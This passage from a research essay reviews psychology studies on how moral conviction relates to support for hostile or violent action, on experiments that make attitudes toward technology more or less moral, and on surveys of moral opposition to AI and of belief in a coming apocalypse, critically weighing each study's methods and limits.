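In his doctoral thesis, *Collective action*, Zaal (2012) reports two studies of sex discrimination at work that he did with four colleagues. They expected moral conviction to lead to support for hostile action mainly in people concerned with duties and with avoiding bad outcomes. Psychologists call this concern a prevention focus, and contrast it with a promotion focus on hopes and gains. A person with a prevention focus tends to see an important goal as a necessity, and so may care less about how to reach it.

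In the first study, 182 women at Leiden University filled in a questionnaire about their focus and then read that women earn about 7 percent less than men for the same work. They rated how much gender equality was a moral conviction for them and how much they supported various actions, including sabotage inside organizations that discriminate. Among women with a strong prevention focus, support for hostile action rose by 0.73 points on a nine-point scale with each standard deviation of moral conviction. Among those with a weak prevention focus, it rose by only 0.13 points, which could have been due to chance.

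In the second study, the researchers created the focus themselves by asking 151 women to write about either what they felt they ought to achieve in their working lives, which encourages a prevention focus, or what they would ideally like to achieve. They also asked whether the women morally objected to hostile action, and controlled for how important fighting discrimination was to them.

Among the women who had written about duties and had only a weak conviction about equality, those with stronger moral objections to hostile action supported it less. Among the women who had written about duties and had a strong conviction, objections made almost no difference. Apparently, some women thought that hostile action was wrong and supported it anyway. This is closer to a direct test of whether the end justifies the means than most of this research, because the women themselves said what they thought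 of the means.

This is still only one result, from about 70 students. The rest of the study also gives some reason for doubt. Among the women who had written about their ideals, moral objections to hostile action had no effect on support for it, regardless of how strong their convictions about equality were. People who think sabotage is wrong should support it less, so perhaps the questions did not measure moral objections very well. The average levels of support Zaal plots are also no higher than the midpoint of the scale. He points out that supporting hostile action is safer than taking part in it, and that people with a prevention focus are often cautious about risk.

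### Convictions against violence

All these studies looked at people whose convictions gave them a reason to attack somebody or damage an employer, but convictions can also give people a reason to refuse. Reifen Tagar, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *When ideology matters*, surveyed 119 Jewish Israelis immediately after a war with the Palestinians. They asked whether people accepted "collateral damage", the euphemism for harm to civilians, and whether they supported retribution or compromise.

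Israelis on the political left and right gave sharply different answers if their views on the conflict were a matter of moral conviction, and much the same answers if they were not. Whether people felt guilt about harm to Palestinians helped explain the difference. To predict whether an Israeli wanted harsher policies, one would therefore have needed to know what that person thought was right, as well as whether the person saw the conflict in moral terms.

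The sample is small once split by both ideology and moral conviction, and people's political views may have caused their guilt instead of the other way round. The violence was also a government's war, which many respondents presumably thought lawful, so those who supported it were not necessarily excusing illegitimate means.

Nussio found more evidence of restraint in Mexico City, where a survey experiment prompted some people to think about morality. They were less favorable to lynching, less willing to take part and more compassionate toward the victim. People who gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity than to fairness and avoiding harm were more favorable to lynching and more likely to have taken part in one. Nussio did not test moral conviction, but his results suggest that it could encourage or prevent lynching, depending on whether a person feels bound to protect the neighborhood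 or never to hurt anyone.

Many people believe that some political violence is justified and some is wrong. The Black Lives Matter activists in *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention* defend riots as a response to state violence, which they consider far worse, but condemn violence that harms Black residents.

### The best predictors of radical intentions

Moral conviction is one of many possible influences on people's willingness to use violence. A 2021 review of 127 studies by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues found 37 factors associated with radical intentions. Bélanger and colleagues tested the 12 strongest against each other in their survey of 40 countries, including anger, past activism and a feeling of being one with the group. Moral conviction was not one of the 12, so the survey cannot show how it compares.

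Three factors were most strongly linked to support for violence after the researchers accounted for the overlap among all the factors. These were moral neutralization (justifying violence to oneself), obsessive passion (a rigid devotion to a cause that a person finds hard to control), and perceived discrimination (the sense that other people treat one's group unfairly). Knowing which party or religion a person supported added little to the prediction once these three were included.

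They also gave a version of the questionnaire to 80 jihadist offenders in Spanish prisons. The table shows how steeply radical intentions rose with each factor in the two surveys. A slope of zero would mean no relationship.

| Factor | Example of what people rated | Slope, 40 countries | Slope, prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying violence | Whether it is all right to fight to protect one's friends | 0.49 | 0.98 |
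| Obsessive passion | Having an almost obsessive feeling for the cause | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Perceived discrimination | Being talked down to for supporting the group | 0.30 | 0.16 (uncertain) |

It is not very surprising that people who justify violence are more willing to use it, and this link does not explain why they justify it. The link is a little more informative than it might seem, because the questions about justifying violence did not mention the person's party or religion. Still, someone who would attack their party's critics is bound to think that some fighting is acceptable.

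Moral conviction might be one reason people come to justify violence. A man might become convinced that abortion is murder, conclude that force against clinics is justified, and then become willing to use it. His conviction would have started the process, but it would seem to make no difference if researchers compared only people who justify violence to the same degree. Alternatively, he might always have been quick to justify violence and later found a cause to suit him. Bélanger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which came first, because they surveyed everyone only once.

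Someone who supports violence might be acting on his moral standards, or he might be looking for an excuse to ignore them. Bélanger and colleagues mostly explain their finding as moral disengagement, the second possibility. But they also write that terrorists typically believe a righteous cause justifies almost any means, which sounds much more like moral conviction. Their questions can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of people would agree that violence is sometimes all right.

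Careless answers may also explain some of the results. In the 40-country survey, people gave low average ratings on radical intentions and all three leading factors. Anyone who ticked boxes at random would have scored well above average on all four measures, and this alone would make the measures correlate. The survey had an early attention check, but some people may have stopped reading later. Random ticking is a less plausible explanation for the prisoners' answers, although prisoners have their own reasons not to be frank about violence.

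### Obsessive and harmonious passion

People with an obsessive passion for a cause feel driven to pursue it and stake their self-worth on it, even when it damages the rest of their lives. People with a harmonious passion may care just as much but can set the cause aside to spend time with family, for example. In the 40-country survey, obsessive passion was one of the best predictors of radical intentions, while harmonious passion was not a consistent predictor.

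In *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism*, Bélanger, Snook and colleagues (2026) offer two explanations for why obsessive passion is the dangerous kind. Obsessed people may push aside whatever competes with the cause, including compassion and respect for the law, and they may take criticism of the cause as an attack on themselves. The paper also describes earlier research in which messages urging peaceful behavior made obsessed people more supportive of violence, unless they first had a chance to affirm their self-worth.

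They then report six studies of 1,735 Americans in total, including Democrats, Republicans, Muslims, environmentalists and supporters of Black Lives Matter. In the first, people looked at pictures of heroes, villains and victims and rated how much they identified with each. Those with a more obsessive passion identified more with the villains, and people who did so supported political violence more. Those with a more harmonious passion identified with the heroes.

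Two of the studies were experiments. Environmentalists identified more with villains and became more supportive of violence after researchers put them into an obsessive frame of mind. Supporters of Black Lives Matter also became more supportive of violence after taking on the role of a villain. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the 40-country survey, though they changed people's answers only in the short term.

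The finding about villains seems to conflict with Skitka's value protection model, in which people defend their moral positions because they want to see themselves as good. But Bélanger and colleagues think obsessed people come to see the villain's role as necessary and justified, and sometimes the hero as naive, without seeing themselves as evil. Such a person could break the law, knowing how it looks to everyone else, and still feel virtuous. Alternatively, some people may just enjoy villains and dislike rules.

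Moral conviction is different from both kinds of passion. A man can be obsessed with a political party, as others are with a football club, without thinking that morality has much to do with it. A woman who has opposed the death penalty on principle for 40 years may do no more about it than write to her senator once a month. Either kind of passion can also accompany a strong moral conviction. It would be useful to ask the same people about both conviction and passion, and see whether conviction still predicts support for violence among those whose passion is harmonious.

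### Peaceful protest and the step to violence

Most people who act on a moral conviction do so peacefully. In *Social movements and collective behavior*, da Costa, Páez and colleagues (2023) combined the results of earlier reviews and found a modest correlation of 0.29 between moral motives and taking part in protests and other collective action. These motives included both moral conviction and the feeling that one's morals are under threat. Some of the research covered violent action, but da Costa and colleagues report that only about two in ten instances of collective behavior are violent.

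Moral motives do not stand out among the reasons for joining protests. Participation had a correlation of 0.44 with agreeing with a movement's goals, 0.36 with believing that the group can succeed and 0.34 with identifying with the group. Most people never protest. In the international surveys that da Costa and colleagues cite, at most 15 percent had joined a peaceful demonstration in the past year, and around 60 percent said they would refuse to take part in one or in other actions such as boycotts.

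Moral conviction may make people more willing to act in general. In Zaal's first study, conviction correlated about equally with support for peaceful action (0.26) and hostile action (0.31). Most people with strong convictions will choose peaceful action while it is available, since it is legal and much safer. Zaal suggests that they are most likely to turn to hostile action when peaceful routes to change are closed. If so, a government that bans demonstrations could make its most convinced opponents more dangerous.

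Even if moral conviction greatly increased support for violence, it would be a poor predictor of who will become violent. If conviction doubled that support from 2 percent to 4 percent, 96 percent of convinced people would still not support it, and most of the other 4 percent would never attack anyone. If 3 percent of American adults support political violence, that is nearly 8 million people, but only a tiny fraction of that number commit any in a given year.

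Bélanger and colleagues treat radical intentions as the step just before violent behavior, but they acknowledge that only a minority of people with extremist beliefs ever become violent. To act, a person also needs a target, an opportunity and usually some help, and must be willing to risk prison or death. The 80 prisoners are the only participants in these studies chosen for their record of ideological violence. But the researchers asked what the prisoners would be willing to do now, not what had led them to act before. They also had no comparison group of equally committed believers who had stayed peaceful, so their results cannot show why the prisoners became violent when others did not.

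## Experiments that make attitudes to a technology more or less moral

Almost all the evidence on moral conviction comes from comparing people who already differ in it. People who see an issue in moral terms may also be angrier or more political than others, and either difference might explain why they excuse a lie or a riot. A better test would be to strengthen the moral convictions of randomly chosen people and then measure what they are willing to accept. Researchers have strengthened convictions in this way, and one team also tested whether people then became less willing to compromise.

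### Moral and practical arguments against an algorithm

In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tried to turn Americans against crime-surveillance technology and algorithms that companies use in hiring. Some participants read moral arguments, which described the technology as harmful, unfair or a threat to freedom. Others read practical arguments that it was expensive and inefficient. A control group read only a neutral description of what the technology does.

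In the first two experiments, participants gave their opinion of the technology and came back a week later to read the arguments and answer again. In the last experiment they answered only once, after reading. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the arguments changed moral conviction compared with the neutral description.

| Technology | Participants | Moral arguments | Practical arguments |
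|---|---|---|---|
| Crime surveillance | 2,151 | +0.24 (harm), +0.16 (freedom) | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Hiring algorithm | 1,590 | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| Hiring algorithm, asked once | 1,015 | +0.55 | −0.20 |

An effect of 0.55 means that about 71 percent of people who read the moral arguments had a stronger conviction than the average person in the control group. The figure would have been 50 percent if the arguments had no effect, and it was about 42 percent for the practical arguments in the same experiment. The moral arguments against hiring algorithms may have had a smaller effect in the earlier experiment because people wanted to stay consistent with what they had said a week before.

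Both kinds of argument turned people against the technology about equally well. In the last experiment, the practical arguments also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, but less moral. This is some of the best evidence that moral conviction is more than strong feeling, since feelings can apparently get stronger in some ways while moral conviction gets weaker.

However, the moral arguments about hiring used words like "immoral", and participants then had to say how far their view was connected to their moral beliefs. Some may have been repeating the language they had just read. Similarly, someone who has just read that an algorithm wastes money may call their opposition less moral only because they are thinking about money.

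### Willingness to compromise

In the last experiment, Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested whether people's behavior changed, which it should not have if they were only repeating words. They asked participants how likely they were to support two candidates for mayor who shared their view of the algorithm, one of whom would never compromise on it. They asked a similar question about working with two managers. Finally, participants played a bargaining game for real money against someone they believed held the opposite view. Each player chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if both chose the same one. The more a policy favored the opponent's side, the more of the money the opponent would get.

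People who had read the moral arguments supported the uncompromising candidate more than the control group did (by 0.22 standard deviations) and offered their opponents less in the game (by 0.16). But they supported the compromising candidate about as much as everyone else did. The effect in the game was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and with this many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

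The practical arguments lowered moral conviction but did not make people more willing to compromise than the neutral description did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that conviction makes people stubborn. In the game, raising conviction by 0.55 standard deviations reduced compromise by 0.16. If conviction caused all of that reduction, lowering it by 0.20 should have increased compromise by only about 0.06, which is probably too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

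Moral conviction may not explain the whole effect, because the researchers could change it only through the arguments they gave people to read, and the moral arguments also made people's attitudes more extreme, more certain, more important to them and more central to who they are. Extremity and certainty are unlikely to explain the whole effect either, since the practical arguments increased both, yet people who read them supported the uncompromising candidate less than people who read the moral arguments. Importance and centrality are harder to rule out, because only the moral arguments increased them.

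### How an attitude becomes moral

Abortion was not always a moral issue in the United States. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt (2018) note in *Attitude moralization* that providers once advertised it openly, and that the doctors who first tried to restrict it mainly wanted to stop competition from midwives and homeopaths.

Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, propose a push-pull model of how a person comes to see an issue as moral. It starts with a moral shock, something upsetting that the person sees or hears, such as a slaughterhouse video. The shock can push them toward a moral view by arousing emotions such as disgust and guilt. It can also lead them to connect the issue to a moral belief they already hold, which psychologists call moral piggybacking. For example, a man who has always thought cruelty wrong may realize that producing meat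 involves it. Other forces pull him back, since he likes meat, his friends eat it, and he may resent anyone who tries to make him feel guilty.

They tested the model in three studies of eating meat. One followed 611 psychology students whose professor often talked about animal welfare. In the other two, 239 and 350 adults recruited online watched videos of animals suffering, spread over about a month. People came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue if thinking about it made them feel emotions such as guilt and disgust, or if they connected it with their existing values. Those who found meat tastier moralized it less.

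Only 57 of the 239 adults who watched the videos came to moralize meat steadily more, by about 1.2 points in total on a five-point scale. Another 46 hardly changed, and 136 moralized it slightly less. Feinberg and colleagues think this last group was reacting against the pressure, but the group's average fall was only about 0.15 points, so it may not mean much. The studies had no comparison group that watched something else, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments on algorithms.

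### Emotion and perceived harm

Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt argue that emotion leads people to moralize an issue more than perceived harm does. They base this on two experiments about abortion and a survey during an election.

In the abortion experiments, participants watched pictures flash on a screen, supposedly as a test of recognition. Some saw aborted fetuses, while others saw abused animals, overflowing toilets or ordinary furniture. Some pictures appeared for a quarter of a second and others for 14 milliseconds, which is too short to recognize them consciously. Participants then answered questions about abortion in what they thought was a separate study. Only those who had consciously seen the fetuses had stronger moral convictions about abortion than people who had seen furniture. In the second experiment, disgust at abortion appeared to explain the increase, while anger and beliefs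 about harm did not.

The pictures did not make abortion more important to people, so this experiment comes closer than the one on algorithms to raising moral conviction without raising attitude strength. Pictures also contain no moral words for participants to repeat.

Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka (2015) describe the election survey in *Moralization and the 2012 U.S. Presidential Election Campaign*. They questioned 1,513 Americans in September 2012 and contacted them again shortly before the vote, when fewer than half replied. Moral conviction about the opposing candidate grew among people who had felt hostile toward him, and moral conviction about the preferred candidate grew among people who had felt enthusiastic about him. Neither fear of the opposing candidate nor the harm people expected him to do predicted such a change.

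Nearly everyone in this survey expected harm, so expected harm was unlikely to predict anything. On a scale where 7 meant "very harmful", supporters of both Barack Obama and Mitt Romney rated the consequences of the other man's victory above 6 on average. Expected harm might have been a predictor in a survey with more optimists.

The results on meat suggest a compromise between the two explanations. The more people believed that animals suffer, the more they moralized eating them, but this link almost disappeared once Feinberg and colleagues accounted for emotions and moral piggybacking. Learning about harm may therefore matter mainly because it upsets people or reminds them of a principle. In the 2021 review, Skitka's group suggests that recognizing harm matters most for issues not yet widely seen as moral, such as eating meat in the United States. Most people already know that others see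 abortion as a moral issue, so a brief shock may be enough to strengthen their convictions.

These studies measured only people's considered opinions about harm, and Skitka and colleagues acknowledge that a quick, intuitive sense of harm might still moralize an attitude. They also say that three studies cannot settle how moralization works in general.

### Believing in an enormous harm

So people can believe something would be terrible without having a moral conviction about it. A large asteroid could kill everyone on Earth, but few people morally oppose asteroids. Almost all of the 2012 voters expected harm if the other side won, yet their moral convictions about the opposing candidate varied widely and averaged about 3 on a five-point scale.

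The experiments on algorithms had similar results. Both moral and practical arguments made people think the technology was riskier, but only the moral arguments made them angrier and more disgusted and strengthened their moral convictions. Fear was not linked to moral conviction.

A person could therefore think that advanced AI is quite likely to kill everyone and still see it as an engineering problem, much as a nuclear engineer sees a meltdown. Another person might put the danger much lower but be disgusted that companies are risking other people's lives. These studies suggest that the second person is more likely to have a moral conviction about AI, although none covered human extinction. The people who give the highest estimates of the danger are not necessarily the most morally committed, or the most willing to break rules.

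However, an enormous harm makes moral piggybacking easy. Nearly everyone already believes that killing is wrong, so they need little further reasoning to think it wrong to build something that might kill everyone. And unlike an asteroid, AI is built by companies, which people can blame.

Moral conviction may also change what people believe about harm. In the election survey by Brandt and colleagues, people with stronger moral convictions about their own candidate later came to expect more good from his victory and, to the researchers' surprise, less harm from his opponent. Skitka and colleagues wrongly write in their 2021 review that these people came to expect more harm from the opponent. So it is unclear whether opposing AI on moral grounds would make people more likely to expect a catastrophe. Surveys on AI cannot settle this because they measure moral opposition and expectations of catastrophe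 at the same time.

### Making attitudes less moral

Much less is known about demoralization, in which an attitude loses moral conviction. The practical arguments against algorithms are the clearest experimental example. Their readers thought more about the technology's cost, and people who thought more about cost had weaker moral convictions, so the arguments seem to have worked by getting people to think about money. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also cite earlier research on mining, in which financial considerations reduced the influence of moral conviction on people's acceptance of mining.

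These arguments gave people a practical reason to *oppose* the technology. Persuading a committed opponent to accept it is probably harder. According to Skitka and colleagues, people with moral convictions tend to resist practical arguments against their position and are more easily persuaded by moral ones. Telling someone who thinks AI is wrong that it will raise economic growth may therefore do little to change their mind. Upsetting evidence for the other side could even strengthen their conviction.

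Calming people down might work better, since emotion helps to create moral convictions, but this is largely untested. It may also be possible to weaken a conviction's effects without changing the conviction itself. The 2021 review cites a study in which moral conviction was less closely linked to intolerance when people were in a mindful state, and more closely linked when they had a lot on their minds.

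Campaigners may not want to demoralize an issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?* notes that uncompromising conviction can be useful to a group fighting for a policy on moral grounds. But practical arguments were about as persuasive as moral ones in these experiments, so a campaign against a technology could win people over with practical arguments without making them more rigid. It might lose some volunteers, since people with moral convictions are more likely to get involved in politics.

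### From compromise to illegitimate means

None of these studies measured whether people would accept or use illegitimate means, such as lying, unfair procedures, damaging property or hurting someone. The experiments on algorithms measured opinions, moral conviction, emotions and compromise, and refusing to compromise is legitimate. The abortion experiments examined moral conviction and the reasons it changed. The studies of meat measured whether people would become vegetarian, donate money, join a protest or write to their representatives.

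There is therefore some evidence that making an attitude more moral makes people less willing to compromise, but these experiments provide no evidence that it makes them more willing to accept illegitimate means. Novak and Skitka list greater acceptance of deception, unfair procedures and violence among the consequences of moral conviction. That may be correct, but the earlier randomized experiments changed something other than conviction, such as whether Smith was guilty or whether most Americans seemed to share a participant's values.

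The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give people either moral or practical arguments against AI, then describe an activist who exaggerates the danger or sabotages a data center. They would need to ask what people think of the act itself, because the moral arguments might make readers like the activist more without making them more accepting of the act.

The effect would probably be small. In Zaal's study of women at Leiden University, moral conviction correlated at 0.31 with support for hostile action. In the last experiment on algorithms, readers of the moral arguments ended up 0.75 standard deviations higher in moral conviction than readers of the practical ones (0.55 above the control group, compared with 0.20 below it). If the link between conviction and support is entirely causal, the same gap here should make the two groups differ in their support for the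 act by about 0.23 standard deviations (0.31 × 0.75), and the researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. In the earlier experiment on hiring, the gap in conviction was only 0.37, which would require about 1,200 people in each group. Even a well-run experiment that found no effect would leave some doubt, because reading a page of arguments is very different from believing for years that a technology is evil.

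## Surveys on moral opposition to AI and belief in a coming catastrophe

Some Americans already think using AI is wrong, without researchers having given them arguments for that view. Others expect the world to end in their lifetime and hold humans responsible. Psychologists have surveyed both groups, and of all surveys, these come closest to testing whether people who treat the danger from AI as a moral absolute are more willing to accept illegitimate means.

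### Opposition that benefits would not change

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello, Côté and colleagues (2026) first looked for moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. They examined 69,890 headlines, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. The headlines described AI in moral terms about as much as they did vaccines and genetically modified organisms, and moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. The researchers also asked people directly, because headlines reflect what editors think will interest readers.

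Researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6 and 44 percent opposed each use. The researchers then looked for three signs that an opponent's motive was moral. The first was consequence insensitivity, which means saying that one's view would stay the same even if the harms or benefits differed from what one expected. For example, an opponent of AI art might say he would still object if the technology were safe and useful. The second was quantity insensitivity, the view that an act is wrong however little of it there is. The third was universalism, the view that an act is wrong everywhere, regardless of local customs.

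Most opponents showed these signs. If only just over half did, absolute opponents made up about 3 percent of Americans for the least unpopular use and 22 percent for the most unpopular. The true shares could be up to twice as high. The result also seems to depend on the use. In an earlier version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companionship and legal AI, but apparently not for the fourth use it covered.

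These questions resemble measures of protected values more than the usual measures of moral conviction. A person who would never use an image generator, whatever the benefits, has an absolute constraint. The test for consequence insensitivity could easily miss an absolute end, such as preventing human extinction at any cost.

Suppose Maria, an illustrator, would refuse to use AI art even if it harmed nobody. Tom uses chatbots every day but thinks a future system may kill everyone, and he would welcome that system if somebody proved it safe. The test would class Tom as a pragmatist because his opposition, unlike Maria's, depends entirely on consequences. Yet Tom has a reason to think sabotage might save billions of lives, whereas Maria can keep to her principle by drawing her own pictures.

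The surveys show that some Americans moralize everyday uses of AI. They included no questions about extinction, lying, sabotage or violence, so they do not show how many people resemble Tom or what either kind of person would excuse.

### One attitude or several

The researchers also tested whether people have a separate moral view of each use of AI or one general view. They used structural equation modeling, a statistical method for finding a few underlying attitudes that could explain many answers. A single underlying attitude explained the answers best, so people who moralized AI art also tended to moralize AI companions and AI legal tools.

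In the earlier version, the researchers took this result as support for the idea that people form moral attitudes first and find their reasons afterwards. That reads too much into it, because the method shows which answers go together but not which belief came first. A woman might decide, after much thought, that AI companies have no right to profit from other people's work without paying for it. She would then object to their art, chatbots and legal tools, and her answers would fit a single factor just as well as those of someone with a vague dislike of machines.

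Distrust of companies is a plausible common cause. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites research by Schepman and Rodway that links negative attitudes to AI with distrust of corporations. The same researchers found that a person can hold positive and negative attitudes to AI at once. This is consistent with the single factor, since moral opposition is only one part of what people think about AI, but the factor should not be treated as a measure of a person's whole attitude.

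Moral objections to AI can also be narrow. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Respondents who thought it morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of weapons that kill without human control, but this objection was only weakly related to their views of military AI in general. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without it.

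### Refusing to use AI at a cost

In their last study, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited earlier participants back, some after 75 days and others after 573, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization in the earlier survey used AI 42 percent less. If each additional standard deviation reduces use by the same proportion, someone two standard deviations higher would use AI about a third as much (0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34).

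This is impressive for research on moral conviction because the researchers observed behavior and had measured attitudes toward AI long before the task. Participants therefore cannot have called AI immoral merely to justify their behavior in it. The finding is still a correlation, and people who moralize AI may also have less practice with it or less faith in its grading, either of which would lead them to use it less.

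These participants gave up a benefit for a principle, as did the people who turned down a few dollars rather than let money go to a group campaigning against their view on pensions. But refusing to use a product is a legitimate way to oppose it. A person who grades essays by hand only makes more work for himself, whereas the student who kept a pen after a disliked verdict broke a rule. Someone's willingness to make sacrifices for a principle doesn't tell us much about whether they would impose losses on others for it.

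### Whether absolute opposition is unreasonable

Inzlicht, one of the paper's authors, is critical of the people it describes. In his summary, he suggests that someone who offers one practical objection after another, each of which fails under mild scrutiny, is probably feeling and not thinking. In his introduction to *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), he calls AI "normal technology" and complains about strong opinions that people refuse to examine.

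Some evidence supports him. Moralizers typically gave practical reasons for their opposition, yet most opponents also said that practical benefits would not change their minds. Someone who says they oppose legal AI because it makes mistakes, but would oppose it just as much if it made none, is not giving their real reason, or at least not their only one.

His real reason may still be a good one. He may think that a defendant is owed judgment by another human being, and mention errors because they are easier to explain to a pollster. Most people would also refuse to accept slavery whatever its economic benefits, and nobody thinks less of them for being insensitive to consequences. The hypothetical question also has a weakness, because people who are told to imagine that AI companions are safe and beneficial may not believe it, and may keep answering about the companions they have read about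 in the news.

*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports a preregistered study in which 587 Americans judged 100 applications of AI. Their moral judgments were systematic and predictable, so they were not simply recoiling from anything with "AI" in the name. Predictable judgments are not necessarily reasoned, however, since disgust is also fairly predictable.

Oldemburgo de Mello is more careful than Inzlicht. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she accepts that absolute opposition to AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people moralize. This seems the right question, because consequence insensitivity shows only that a person will not trade a principle away. A survey can't settle whether the principle deserves that protection, which is a question for ethics.

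Whether a moral conviction is well founded also affects the acceptance of illegitimate means less than one might expect. Abolitionists had excellent reasons for their conviction, and some of them killed for it, while a person who opposes AI for poor reasons may do nothing more than avoid chatbots.

### Believing that the end is near

In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans using a questionnaire they had developed in six pilot studies with 2,079 participants. They recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Nearly a third of respondents thought the world would end in their lifetime. The national share may differ, because the researchers chose the sample for its religious diversity.

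The questionnaire covers five dimensions: how soon a person expects the end, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will, how much control the person feels over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Most earlier research had asked only whether people thought the end was near. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including unregulated AI). Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and how far they would support extreme action against it.

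UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action. Those who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic government intervention. People who expected God to end the world were less supportive. These links remained when the researchers controlled for traits such as neuroticism, conservatism and a tendency to believe in conspiracies.

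The study did not single out people who warn that AI will soon kill everyone, so this unfavorable result may not apply to them, even though they expect a near and human-caused end almost by definition. Participants were not necessarily answering about the catastrophe they expected. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone could have been answering about supply chains, and some answers about AI could have come from people who expected a nuclear war. With five groups, only about 280 people would have answered about technology, too few to reliably detect a correlation much below 0.17.

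The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more tolerant of the risks but also gave more support to extreme action against them. Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that people who expect to play a part in the apocalypse, and a utopia after it, can put up with threats that distress others. That may explain the tolerance. The support for extreme action could come from people who like the idea of sweeping away the present order, whatever the stated purpose. Careless answers could also explain it, as they could in the 40-country survey of radical intentions.

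### What "extreme action" meant

Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the paper's description of the three extreme actions that participants were supporting: devoting 10 percent of America's GDP to the risk, "instituting martial law", and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

The first action is drastic, since it would cost about $3 trillion a year, but it is legitimate because Congress could vote for it. Martial law is harder to classify. A government would impose it, perhaps with some legal authority, but it puts soldiers in charge of civilians and can suspend ordinary courts. Someone who supports it is at least willing to give up normal procedures. Overthrowing the government is the only one of the three that is clearly illegal, but the wording doesn't mention violence. A participant could have had in mind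 a coup or millions of people refusing to leave the streets.

Published accounts of the study report support for extreme action as a whole, which makes the finding hard to interpret. Suppose people rated each action from 1 to 7 and the researchers averaged the ratings. Someone who strongly favored the spending and completely rejected the other two actions (7, 1 and 1) would score 3, as would someone who mildly disliked all three (3, 3 and 3). It would be quite sensible for people who expect a near, human-caused end to want mainly to spend more money on preventing it, but much more worrying if they wanted to overthrow the government.

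The participants also said what should happen, not what they would do themselves, so wanting the government to declare martial law is not a radical intention.

Polls on AI suggest that most people who fear a catastrophe want lawful remedies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported safety standards that might slow development. These are ordinary political demands, but the poll had no question about what people would accept if the government ignored them.

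### Moralization without catastrophe, catastrophe without morality

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues measured moral opposition to AI, but not whether people expected it to cause a catastrophe. Billet and colleagues measured expectations of a catastrophe and asked whether humans will cause the end, but they did not measure moral conviction. A person who thinks humans will cause the end might expect it to happen through bad luck, without anyone having done anything wrong.

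Together, the two results don't show that people who both moralize AI and expect it to kill everyone are especially ready to accept extreme measures. The two beliefs may seldom occur together. An illustrator who finds AI art immoral may think talk of extinction is marketing by AI companies, and someone who expects extinction may see no moral question in it. Even among people with both beliefs, the combined effect might be no larger than the effect of either one.

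The people with both beliefs may also be a small part of the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilize people in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children had the most. Many people tell pollsters they worry about human survival, but apparently few see this as a reason to act.

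### A study that would join them

A direct test would apply the standard items on moral conviction to *building* more powerful AI, since a person can find it monstrous to build a superintelligence but harmless to use a chatbot. The same respondents would also say how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction, how soon, and whether anyone would be to blame.

Researchers could also adapt the test of consequence insensitivity to detect an absolute end. They could ask opponents whether they would still want development stopped if the chance of extinction were one in a hundred, then one in a million, and if stopping it meant that many people AI could have saved would die. Tom would change his answer at some point, but a person who never did would be treating prevention as an absolute end. Researchers should ask separately which acts people would refuse to commit even to prevent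 extinction, because such an absolute constraint could cancel the effect of an absolute end.

Attitude strength and age are both obvious controls. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, including 70 percent of those under 30 and 57 percent of those aged 65 and over. Younger people are also less firmly against political violence. PRRI's *Political Violence Webinar Slides 2026* (2026) cover five acts: damaging property, publishing a political opponent's private information, and imprisoning, attacking or killing an opponent. Among people aged 65 and over, 58 percent completely disagreed that imprisoning an opponent was justified, and more than 80 percent completely rejected each of the other acts. Among those under 30, only 41 percent completely rejected imprisonment, and between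 50 and 62 percent completely rejected each of the others. End-of-world beliefs are also generally more common among the young. Researchers who did not control for age could therefore mistake a difference between age groups for a link between opposition to AI and acceptance of violence.

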